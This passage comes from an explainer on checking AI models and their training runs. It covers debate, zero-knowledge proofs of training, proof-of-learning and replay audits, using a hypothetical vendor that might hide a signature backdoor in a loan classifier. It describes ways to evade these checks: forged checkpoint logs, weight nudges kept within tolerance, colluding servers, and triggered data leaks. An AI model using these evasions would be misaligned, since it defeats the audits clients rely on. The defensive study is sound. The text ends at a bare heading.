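A debate adds a second prover, which does part of the verifier's work. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2024 that a judge can verify any polynomial-time computation while consulting human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this result assumes the task can be written as a computation that occasionally asks a person for a judgement, and that those judgements are correct by definition. The result also needs an honest debater that can find the false step in the other's argument. If Snoogle supplied both debaters, a trigger could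 make the honest one keep quiet. Experiments with language models as judges have had mixed results. Hammond and Adam-Day report that Zachary Kenton and colleagues found debate better than having one model argue its case, but only slightly better than letting the judge decide alone. Kenton's team had not trained its models to debate.

### A human checker who makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops the assumption that people judge correctly and examines how much evidence a passed check provides if the human checker sometimes errs.

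Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the reviewer makes no mistake, and let c be the lowest probability that the reviewer carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, every check that the reviewer gets wrong passes. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check, and rejects the claim at the first failure. If the reviewer accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ. This holds for every prover, including one that adapts to the reviewer's earlier questions.

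The number of checks needed depends on how likely each check is to expose a false claim. Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. A reviewer checks requirements at random and is right 95 percent of the time. If the schedule breaks just one requirement, each check has less than a 1 percent chance of finding the problem. To bring δ down to 5 percent, the schedule must pass 314 checks. The reviewer will almost certainly make mistakes over that many checks, so the theory gives almost no guarantee that a correct schedule would pass.

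Checking a matrix product works much better, because the random column of zeros and ones exposes any wrong product at least half the time. The paper compares five such checks with multiplying the matrices directly, given the same total effort. The target is to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones.

| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
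|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The full multiplication misses the first target even though it would expose every error if the reviewer carried it out perfectly. The five short checks meet both targets. These figures rest on the paper's assumptions about how hard each task is for a person, not on measurements of reviewers. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets too.

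The guarantee also requires c to hold whatever the model writes. That is plausible when a reviewer compares two times in a timetable with the original records. It is harder to defend when the reviewer judges an explanation written by the model, because a dishonest model can word it to cause mistakes. A 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that explanations from language models helped people check facts more efficiently but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

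## Cryptographic proofs that a training run was carried out as declared

The bank can't demand a proof that each loan prediction is correct, because it has no checkable definition of a correct one. But if Snoogle could prove that an agreed training procedure produced the classifier weights it delivers, the bank wouldn't have to search them for a signature circuit.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, published by Garg, Goel and colleagues in 2023, requires such a proof to show that the prover has a model M and a dataset D matching two published commitments, and that M results from training on D with a declared algorithm L. A commitment is a short string that binds a party to data it has not revealed. Snoogle can later prove that a particular record belongs to the committed dataset, but it can't swap the dataset for another that fits the same string. The bank receives the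 two commitments, the proof and the specification of L, which includes the network's architecture, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps.

### From a training run to a short proof

Training repeats one operation many times. The program takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's errors on them, computes the gradient (how the error changes with each weight), and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the error. A proof of training follows the same structure.

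1. Snoogle commits to the data and the initial weights, and agrees with the bank on the training program. The two also have to fix the program's random coins, since Snoogle could otherwise choose them to its advantage.
2. It writes one training step as a list of equations that use only addition and multiplication. All numbers are whole numbers modulo a large prime p, which mathematicians call a finite field.
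3. For each step, it commits to the new weights and proves that they satisfy the equations, given the old weights and the batch.
4. It links the steps. The weights after step 1 are the weights before step 2, so both proofs must refer to the same commitment.
5. It compresses the chain into one short proof, which the bank checks against the commitments to the data, the initial weights and the final model.

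Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) compress the proof recursively in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Each new proof shows that the latest step was carried out correctly and that a valid proof exists for all the steps before it. The bank therefore needs only the last proof, whose length doesn't grow with the number of steps. Snoogle also doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop training.

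*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead stacks the matrices from many layers and training steps into one large block and proves all their products together. This is possible because once the prover has committed to all intermediate values, it no longer has to prove the steps in the order they happened. Stacking N products adds only about log N to the size of this part of the proof, whereas separate proofs would take N times the space.

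In an interactive proof, the bank would send Snoogle random questions. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, many systems let the prover compute the questions itself, by applying a cryptographic hash function to everything it has sent so far. Snoogle can't know a question until it has fixed the messages that come before. But with unlimited computing power, it could try different messages until the hash function produced a question it could answer convincingly even though its claim was false. Such a proof is therefore sound only against provers with realistic computing power, whereas the verifier for greatest common divisors was safe against any prover.

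### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check a product C = AB by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random column vector r. In a finite field, the entries of r can take many more values than zero and one, so one round is enough.

Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101, and the prover claims this product:

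| A | B | Claimed C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 51 |

The last entry should be 50. The verifier picks r = (10, 20) at random. It computes Br = (170, 230), which is (69, 28) modulo 101, and then A(Br) = (125, 319), which is (24, 16). For the claimed product it gets Cr = (630, 1,450), which is (24, 36). The second entries differ, so it rejects the claimed product.

The difference between 36 and 16 is 20, the second entry of r, so this error goes undetected only if that entry is 0, which has a probability of 1 in 101. In a 128-bit field, the size Garg and colleagues use, the probability would be about 1 in 10³⁸.

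Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read every entry of all three matrices. A training run has millions of matrix products, and Snoogle wants to keep the entries secret. Most of the systems below therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992. It lets a prover show that a long list of numbers adds up to a claimed total, and each entry of a matrix product is such a total.

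Take the claim that 3, 1, 4 and 7 add up to 15. These four numbers are the values of the polynomial

g(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y + 5xy

at the points where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, s(x) = 4 + 7x. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 4 + 11 = 15.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10, and computes s(10) = 74. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 74.
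3. The prover sends g(10, y) as a function of y, which is t(y) = 13 + 48y. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 13 + 61 = 74.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 20, and computes t(20) = 973. It compares this with the polynomial itself, g(10, 20) = 3 + 10 − 40 + 1,000 = 973, and accepts.

A prover that claims a sum of 16 has to send a false line in the first step, such as 5 + 6x. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly has the wrong value. At x = 10, for example, it gives 65 instead of 74. The prover must then defend another false claim in the next round, and this repeats until the last step, where the verifier compares the result with the true polynomial.

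Adding four numbers directly would be quicker, but each round halves the list, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, with a few numbers to check in each. For the last step, the verifier needs only the value of g at one random point. The prover can use its commitment to prove that value without revealing anything else. For a matrix product, the protocol reduces a claim about all entries of C to one value each from the polynomials for A, B and C.

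### Rounding and non-linear functions

Training programs calculate with fractions, and a finite field has none. The prover therefore stores each number as a whole number at a fixed scale. At a scale of 100, for example, 1.23 becomes 123 and 4.56 becomes 456. Their product is 56,088, which is at a scale of 10,000, so the program has to divide by 100 and drop the remainder before it can continue. The field has no operation for this. The prover instead supplies the quotient 560 and the remainder 88, and the equations check that

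56,088 = 100 · 560 + 88

and that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. This second condition is a range check. If a programmer forgot it, Snoogle could supply the quotient 0 and the remainder 56,088. The equation would hold, and the proof would confirm that 1.23 times 4.56 is zero.

A division of this kind follows almost every multiplication, and Garg and colleagues call these divisions one of the main difficulties in proving training. The activation functions between a network's layers are another difficulty. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, which no short formula of additions and multiplications can do. Sun and colleagues have the prover commit to two extra numbers for each input z, its absolute value a and a bit b that is 1 if z is positive. The equations then check that z = a(2b − 1) and that the output is ab. The same bit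 determines the gradient, which passes through ReLU unchanged if b = 1 and becomes zero if b = 0.

To save work, the prover combines the three equations into one. It shows that e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² = 0 for a random r that the verifier picks, where the errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the amounts by which the equations fail. This sum can be zero for at most two values of r unless all three errors are zero. Range checks are needed here too. Without them, if z = −3, a dishonest prover could supply a = −3 and b = 1, which satisfies both equations with the output −3 instead of the correct 0.

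For more complicated functions, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Softmax, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities, needs such tables. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that softmax takes 56 to 64 percent of the proving time in a system for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The large matrix products with the model's weights take only about 4 to 6 seconds of the total 41 to 59.

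All this means that a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it covers. Proving that a model produced a given output takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the model, according to benchmarks cited in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Many of the checks are redundant, because the software adds a full set to every operation even if a neighbouring operation already guarantees the same thing. The paper's tool removes about a quarter of the equations on average and shortens proving time by a third.

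Removing checks by hand is risky. Suppose the equations require that x + y = 10 and that x and y both lie between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because the other check and the sum imply it. But if both are removed, x = −5 and y = 15 would pass. Xue and colleagues point out that missing checks have let attackers forge transactions in deployed proof systems. A bank that relies on a proof of training therefore also relies on whoever wrote the equations, much as a user of Lean relies on its kernel.

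Rounding affects the model as well as the proof. If the smallest fraction the program can store is 1/65,536, it rounds a weight change of a millionth to zero, and a network trained with small steps may stop learning. Snoogle would have to train in the same rounded arithmetic that the proof uses, and accept a somewhat different model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report that their approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent.

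### What zero knowledge adds

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. To achieve this, the prover masks its commitments and messages with random values that cancel out in the verifier's checks.

This matters because Snoogle might otherwise refuse to give a proof, though it doesn't make the proof any more convincing. If the bank could see the data, the weights and every intermediate result, it could repeat the training itself, but Snoogle would have given away its product and perhaps other people's financial records. Garg and colleagues mention a company that wants to prove it trained a model itself after a competitor accuses it of theft. The proof would defeat its purpose if it revealed the model to that competitor.

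Because the dataset is secret, the bank can't browse it for odd examples and has to ask for a separate proof of any property it cares about, such as that all the records come from a certain source. A zero-knowledge proof that Snoogle trained correctly on D does not rule out poisoned examples in D.

### What the proofs cost

| System | Year | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
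|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 70 minutes for the whole run | Under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| Sun and colleagues | 2023 | Network with 8 layers and 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step (64 examples) | Grows more slowly than the number of steps | Grows more slowly than the number of steps |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 2024 | Image classifier with 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step (16 examples) | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
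| Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER* | 2025 | Recurrent text model with 12 million weights | 70 seconds per step | 0.165 MB | 0.02 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | 2025 | Fine-tuning of a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4 to 6 MB | Under 0.2 seconds |

The figures from 2023 and 2024 are dated, but they show that proving a training run takes far more computation than the run itself. Garg and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. They used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The training took about one second, or 11.5 seconds in finite-field arithmetic. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for checks on the data that Snoogle could reuse if it trained another model on the same records. An earlier attempt by other researchers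 to prove the training of a linear model had run out of memory with 2,000 records.

The two systems with 10 million weights differ by a factor of about a thousand in time per step, but they do different work. The image classifier, VGG-11, applies each weight at many positions in the image, so a step involves more arithmetic per weight. The 15 minutes also include the work needed to keep the final proof's size and checking time independent of the number of steps. Li and Fan obtain the same property for recurrent networks, which process text one character at a time, by merging the proofs of single steps in a tree.

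This may be good enough for a loan classifier. Many banks could work with logistic regression on a few hundred thousand records, and a proof that takes an hour or so is no obstacle. But logistic regression has little room for a backdoor, since a weighted sum can't verify a signature. Backdoors are a more serious threat in large networks, where proofs take far more computation.

Proving a 100,000-step training run for a language model with 10 billion weights would take about 2,900 years if proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, each batch contains only 16 examples, and the prover is as fast as the one Abbaszadeh and colleagues built in 2024. Each step would take 1,000 times 15 minutes, or more than ten days. The total would be roughly 185 years based on Li and Fan's 70 seconds instead. Proofs of real runs would probably take much longer, because language models learn from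 thousands of passages in each batch.

If the developer saved the weights after every step, 2,900 machines could each prove some of the steps and finish within a year. The saved weights would fill about two petabytes at two bytes per weight. Speeding up a single proof is harder. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) studied proofs of a model's outputs and found that adding processor threads does little to reduce proving time. Because proofs take so much time and computing, other researchers replay parts of a training run or rely on secure hardware to attest to it.

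Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove. Akgül and colleagues keep the weights of a public language model fixed and train only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters. At 17 to 31 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. These figures need independent confirmation, since they come from a preprint that strays at length into unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. Even if they are correct, the proof takes the public model as its declared starting point, including any backdoor that model already contains.

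### Proving a result instead of a run

One way to avoid proving 100,000 steps is to prove a property of the final weights instead. For some models, including logistic regression, the training error is a convex function of the weights, which means it is shaped like a bowl. An approach called "optimum vicinity", presented at the security conference CCS in 2025, proves that the final weights lie close to the bottom of this bowl, however the trainer got there.

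A bowl-shaped error function with one weight shows why this can take little computation. If the error is (w − 3)², its slope at w is 2(w − 3). A prover that shows the slope is between −0.02 and 0.02 has therefore shown that w is within 0.01 of 3, the best value. This requires calculating the gradient on the dataset only once, however many steps the training took.

In deep networks the error has many valleys and flat stretches, so a gradient near zero is little evidence of how the model was produced. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues rebuilt networks so that gradient descent would leave them unchanged. Those networks would pass a test for small gradients with their backdoors intact.

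Liang and colleagues' method also proves a property of the trained model, but it works for large language models. An auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word. The auditor reveals the test passages only after the trainer has committed to the weights. The trainer then proves how the committed model scores on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer can't tune the model to the test.

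They estimate the proving time at 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. These numbers are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, on artificial data, rather than timings of a complete proof. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters, but the trainer does this only once per model.

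The work's full title calls this a "proof of training", but the proof doesn't cover the training steps, as the researchers acknowledge. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, would class it as verifiable testing, which certifies a model's score on declared data. They reserve the term "verifiable training" for proofs that the weights come from the declared procedure. The distinction matters because a model with a signature backdoor passes this test, just as it passes PAC verification. The method of Liang and colleagues does protect an auditor against an inflated score or a swapped model, at a scale that proofs of whole training runs can't yet reach.

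### What a valid proof rules out

Suppose Snoogle trains the loan classifier honestly, obtains a valid proof and then adds its signature circuit. The altered model no longer matches the commitment to M. If Snoogle hands over the weights, the bank can detect the change by checking them against the commitment. If the bank only sends applications to Snoogle's server, it doesn't know which model evaluates them, so it also needs a proof with each decision that the committed model produced that decision. Garg and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of proof.

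Snoogle can't insert the circuit during the run either. Once the data, the initial weights, the training program and the random coins are fixed, the equations allow only one result for each step. If Snoogle changed a single weight by hand at step 5,000, it would have to prove a false equation, which soundness makes practically impossible.

Unlike post-hoc inspection, this guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the backdoor. A training run would fail the check if Snoogle had departed from the declared procedure to insert a backdoor, even the statistically undetectable one of Bogdanov and colleagues.

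The bank needs to read the declaration carefully, because the architecture can include a module that a loan classifier does not need, and the training program can contain a line that inserts one. The bank receives the specification, so it can see both, and they are easier to find there than in ten million trained weights. The initial weights are harder to check. If Snoogle starts from an existing model, the bank also needs evidence of how that model was made, because a backdoor built to survive gradient descent would remain even if Snoogle trained the model exactly as declared. Starting from random weights avoids this problem, provided that the weights really are random.

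### Privacy as a property of the training process

Some things a buyer may want to know are not facts about the finished model at all. Differential privacy, a standard guarantee for the people whose records a model learns from, is one of them. A training algorithm T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible models,

P(T(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(T(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

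With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including one borrower's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5 percent more likely. Someone who studies the model can therefore learn very little about whether that borrower was in the data. Training algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise.

The definition compares what an algorithm does on two datasets, but a finished model comes from only one. An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same weights is perfectly private. A second algorithm that outputs those same weights if a certain borrower's record is present, and zeros if it isn't, completely reveals whether the record is there. On a dataset with the record, both algorithms produce identical models, so no one can tell from the model which algorithm produced it.

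An auditor could instead run the trainer's algorithm on many datasets of its choice and compare the results. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that this can fail too. They adapt the signature backdoor to a company that offers private training as a service. The company reserves a small part of the dataset for a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the company trains without privacy protection, and otherwise it trains as promised. An auditor without the signing key can't produce a valid signature, so the algorithm trains privately in every test.

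A second version works on the finished model. A customer who sends a query with a valid signature receives the training data, while everyone else gets the ordinary prediction. If Snoogle had trained the loan classifier on the records of another bank's customers, it could sell access to those records through a model that passes every test based on queries alone. As with the signature backdoor of 2022, the proof of undetectability doesn't cover auditors who can read the code.

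Bell and colleagues therefore use an interactive proof with the trainer. Their method applies to convex problems and checks where each stage of the training ended, as in the example of the bowl. The more obvious method, verifying every step of a private training run, including the random choice of each batch and the noise in each update, makes the verifier's work grow with the length of the training.

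1. The trainer commits to all n training examples. It divides them into groups of one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on, which makes about log₂ n groups.
2. For each group, it looks for the weights that minimise the error on that group plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. It commits to the result.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the gradient at these weights is close to zero.
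4. The trainer and the verifier together generate random noise that neither of them can choose. They add it to the committed weights, and the next group starts from the sum.

The penalty, which gets stronger from one group to the next, makes the loss rise more steeply around its minimum. A small gradient then guarantees that the weights are close to the minimum, and replacing one record moves the minimum only slightly. The noise is large enough to hide that movement. The verifier doesn't have to know how the trainer found the minimum, so it checks each example's gradient once, even if the trainer went through the data a hundred times.

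Bell and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression that decides whether a handwritten digit is a zero, using a standard collection of 60,000 digit images. Verification took about three hours on a laptop. They compare this with about 100 hours for a 2024 method, which had to verify roughly 225,000 gradients and many more noise values. The comparison is approximate because the hardware and settings differed.

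The new method requires fewer gradients for verification than for training, but each one takes far more computation inside a proof. The training itself took less than 20 seconds on a graphics card. The number of gradients also grows with the dataset, so a million records of the same kind would take about 50 hours on the same laptop. In principle, anyone could check a public record of the exchange if the verifier's random choices came from a trusted public source, but the version that Bell and colleagues programmed convinces only the verifier that took part.

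The same check can certify, at least approximately, that a company has removed someone's data from a model on request. The company searches for new weights that fit the remaining records, proves that the gradient on those records is small, and adds noise. This guarantee also concerns how the weights were produced. The check requires a strongly convex error function, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so neither guarantee extends to an entire deep network. A company could apply the method to a network's last layer, using features that another model has learned from public data.

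## Checking a training run by replaying parts of it

Proving every step of a long training run for a language model with 10 billion weights would take centuries. Repeating the run takes about as much computation as the original, and repeating one percent of it takes about one percent as much. The bank could therefore have Snoogle save its work along the way, then recompute some of the steps itself. This check gives a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic proof. Its strength depends on how many steps the bank recomputes, how it chooses them, and how closely its results have to match Snoogle's.

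### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed this approach for owners who need to show that they trained a disputed model, and for developers who spread training over machines they don't trust. During training, the prover keeps a log of:

- the weights after every k steps, known as checkpoints;
- which examples went into each batch;
- a hash of those examples, so that the prover can't substitute others later;
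- settings such as the learning rate.

The verifier first runs a statistical test to see whether the initial weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, it needs a proof-of-learning for that model too. The verifier then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps on the logged data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log as

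d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where θᵢ stands for the weights at checkpoint i, xᵢ for the data logged there, g for the training procedure, d for a measure of distance, and ε for the tolerance.

To save work, the verifier checks only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training changes the weights in small steps, while a forged log would probably contain at least one large change.

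For a model with 10 billion weights, a log of every checkpoint in a 100,000-step run takes up two petabytes. Saving only every hundredth checkpoint reduces that to 20 terabytes, but small differences between the original run and the replay have more time to grow between checkpoints, so the verifier has to tolerate larger differences.

### Why an honest replay does not match

These differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

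Graphics processors (GPUs) keep more digits but have the same problem. Different types divide a matrix product among their processing units differently, so they add the same numbers in different orders. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that three types of GPU produced different weights even with identical software, data order and random seed.

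A verifier that required an exact match would therefore reject honest trainers, but a tolerance also lets dishonest ones alter the weights slightly. Suppose honest replays end up within 0.01 of the logged weights, and the verifier accepts anything within 0.02. Snoogle could then push the weights by 0.01 towards a backdoor in every interval. The verifier starts each replay from Snoogle's checkpoint, so it doesn't detect that the pushes add up. After 1,000 intervals they could total 10, even if the verifier replayed every interval, because each one would pass.

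In 2022 Zhang and colleagues showed that forgers could exploit the tolerance. A forger who has obtained a finished model invents a series of checkpoints leading to it, each differing from the one before by no more than the tolerance. This can take less computation than training the model.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included most of the inventors of proof-of-learning, found that the forgery by Zhang and colleagues worked only under loose settings, such as a tolerance of 10 percent after 100 steps. A verifier could stop it by requiring more frequent checkpoints. But the paper also presented forgeries that worked under many settings and took a fraction of the computation. Some exploited the tolerance, while others exploited the rule of checking the largest changes by making those changes valid and hiding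 false ones among the smaller changes.

Setting a smaller tolerance for smaller weight changes stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues couldn't prove that it would stop future attacks, because nobody has a precise enough model of how rounding errors affect the training of deep networks. Proof-of-learning can still expose careless cheating, but it hasn't been proven sound.

### Making two machines agree exactly

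Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. The trainer and an auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation, such as a layer of the network. Rounding errors first appear in the last digits, so dropping those digits usually removes the errors.

Rounding fails when a result lies near the midpoint between two rounded values. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor does the same and also gets 2. But if the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both would round to 2 without the log, and copying "down" would give the auditor 1. So the trainer logs its decision only when the result is far enough from a rounded value.

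With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when fully training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The method relies on a limit, which the researchers set by experiment, on how far two GPUs' results can differ in a single operation.

Exact agreement lets the two parties settle disputes with very little computation:

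1. The trainer hashes every checkpoint, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
2. The auditor repeats the whole training run and builds its own tree. If the roots match, all the checkpoints match.
3. If the roots differ, the two parties compare hashes further down the tree and halve the disputed part each time. With 100,000 checkpoints, they need about 17 comparisons to find the last checkpoint on which they agree.
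4. A judge recomputes only the interval after that checkpoint and decides who is right.

One honest auditor is enough to expose Snoogle, and a dishonest auditor can't win with a false accusation. If Snoogle refuses to reveal a hash in time, it fails the audit.

Because the auditor repeats every step, it detects even a single false one. A signature circuit added by hand would change the hash even if it never affected an ordinary loan application. However, a full audit takes at least as much computation as the training. Srivastava and colleagues propose that clients request one when they notice suspicious behaviour. But the bank wouldn't notice an undetectable backdoor, so it would have to order audits routinely or at random.

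### Sending the same work to several trainers

A client without its own hardware can have cloud providers check each other. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) divides the training run into short sub-runs, which a main server carries out. For some randomly chosen sub-runs, the client sends the same starting weights and task to several other servers, then measures the distance between each pair of models that the servers return.

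Honest servers return similar models, because their results differ only through rounding and other chance effects. A server that inserts a backdoor has to train its model on a second task, which moves the model away from the others. The client doesn't need to know what the backdoor looks like. In an experiment where half the servers were malicious and each inserted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6 percent of the malicious ones. It also worked with only three servers.

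Jia and colleagues assume that the servers don't collude and that malicious ones don't use identical backdoors. If Snoogle secretly controlled two of three servers and planted the same backdoor on both, their models would agree and the honest server would look like the outlier.

The distance measure also limits what the method can find. Zest, the measure that worked best, compares models' behaviour rather than their weights. The researchers argue that every backdoor changes a model's overall behaviour. This may hold for the backdoors they tested, which models learn from examples. But a signature backdoor changes the output on a negligible share of inputs, so a comparison of behaviour would probably miss it.

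### How many steps to check

Most methods check a random sample of steps to avoid repeating the whole run. Suppose the verifier checks each step with probability p, independently of the others, and always recognises a false step when it checks one. A single false step then escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching the trainer is

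1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01, this gives:

| False steps | Chance of catching the trainer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so a trainer that falsifies 300 steps faces the same risk of being caught in a run of 10,000 steps as in a run of a million.

Replaying randomly chosen steps works well against a trainer that cheats to save computing time, because skipping only a few steps saves almost no time. It works less well against backdoors, because Snoogle can train honestly and then replace the weights in one false step if the declared architecture has room for a signature circuit. If the bank checks 1 percent of the steps (p = 0.01), it will miss the false step 99 times out of 100. To catch it with 95 percent probability, the bank would have to check 95 percent of all steps.

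The bank could also check every unusually large weight change, which would expose such a crude swap. But Snoogle could spread the swap over 20 steps to make each change smaller, and random checks would then catch it only 18 percent of the time. Poisoning may also need only a few false steps, since a small number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor and one batch can hold thousands of examples.

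The formula also assumes that Snoogle can't predict which steps the bank will check, so the bank must choose them after Snoogle has committed to its results.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replay to the trainer's own machine. A recording program runs alongside the training and produces a certificate, which a verifier can check without training anything. For each step, the program does the following:

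1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state (extra values, such as running averages, that training carries from step to step), and a hash of the batch.
2. After the update, it records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. It derives a pseudorandom number from the records so far, which determines whether to check this step. In the experiments, it checked about 1 percent of steps.
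4. If it checks the step, it runs the declared update again and compares the results with the records. It also enters the value of one randomly chosen weight in the certificate.
5. It adds a hash of the previous record and signs the new one with a key that it uses only once.

The hashes link the records into a chain, so changing an old record would invalidate the later ones. The trainer can't know whether the program will check a step until after committing to the result. The replay uses the same compiled training program on the same machine, which largely avoids the differences between types of GPU.

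Copying and hashing all the weights at every step would slow training down too much. The program instead records a sketch, which combines the weights in each row of a matrix into a few weighted sums. For example, if a row contains the weights 3, 3 and 0, and the sketch multiplies them by 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, the sum is 3. Changing the first weight to 5 changes the sum to 11/3. To keep the sum at 3, a cheater also has to change another weight, for example the second from 3 to 2.

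In general, a sketch with l sums per row detects any change to l or fewer weights in a row. Liu and Sharma prove this for exact arithmetic and test how the sketch performs with rounded numbers.

The language models tested had 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. For the largest, on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs and with 1 percent of steps checked, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These measurements covered 100 million tokens of training, far fewer than a model of this size needs, so they show the overhead but not a complete certified run. Training was also split across GPUs that spent much of their time exchanging data, and the program could do some of its copying during those exchanges.

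When Liu and Sharma inserted, removed or replaced training data, the program almost always detected the change at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The detection rates closely matched their theory. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes k large. A trainer that put all its false data into a few steps would have a better chance of escaping detection.

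They also attacked the sketch directly. Starting from an honest model with 100 million weights, they searched for changes that would alter its output on chosen texts but leave the sketch and the output on training texts the same. The sketch detected every modified model they report. Trying to keep the sketch unchanged also limited how much they could alter the output on the chosen texts without damaging the model elsewhere.

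The worst-case theorem guarantees much less than these experiments suggest, because it allows for a cheater who finds a change the sketch can't detect. A check then exposes the false step only if the one randomly chosen weight is among those that changed. If such a change affects 1,000 of a billion weights, the chance of catching it is 0.01 × 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in 100 million. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ therefore applies only if the sketch reveals every false step that the program checks.

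The certificate also depends on the recording program, which holds the secret signing keys but runs on a computer whose training code, memory and storage Snoogle controls. Liu and Sharma protect the keys by scrambling the part of the program that uses them. They assume that the trainer can't imitate this part, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the certificate, and they call this an engineering assumption. If it fails, Snoogle can sign a valid certificate for a run that never happened. A cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly could replace the assumption, but it would take more computation.

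Liu and Sharma also assume that a trainer can't hide much undeclared information in the initial weights, because the verifier can inspect them. The theorems about undetectable backdoors show that inspection isn't enough. As with a cryptographic proof of training, the bank needs random initial weights or evidence of how the starting model was trained.

Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first to certify the training of language models with more than a billion weights at practical overheads. The earlier work they review includes no proof of training from a frontier developer for one of its models. The closest is a 2026 proposal by Pierre Peigné and colleagues to verify frontier training with dedicated hardware. Liu and Sharma describe this proposal as a formal sketch.

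### Random audits with a financial penalty

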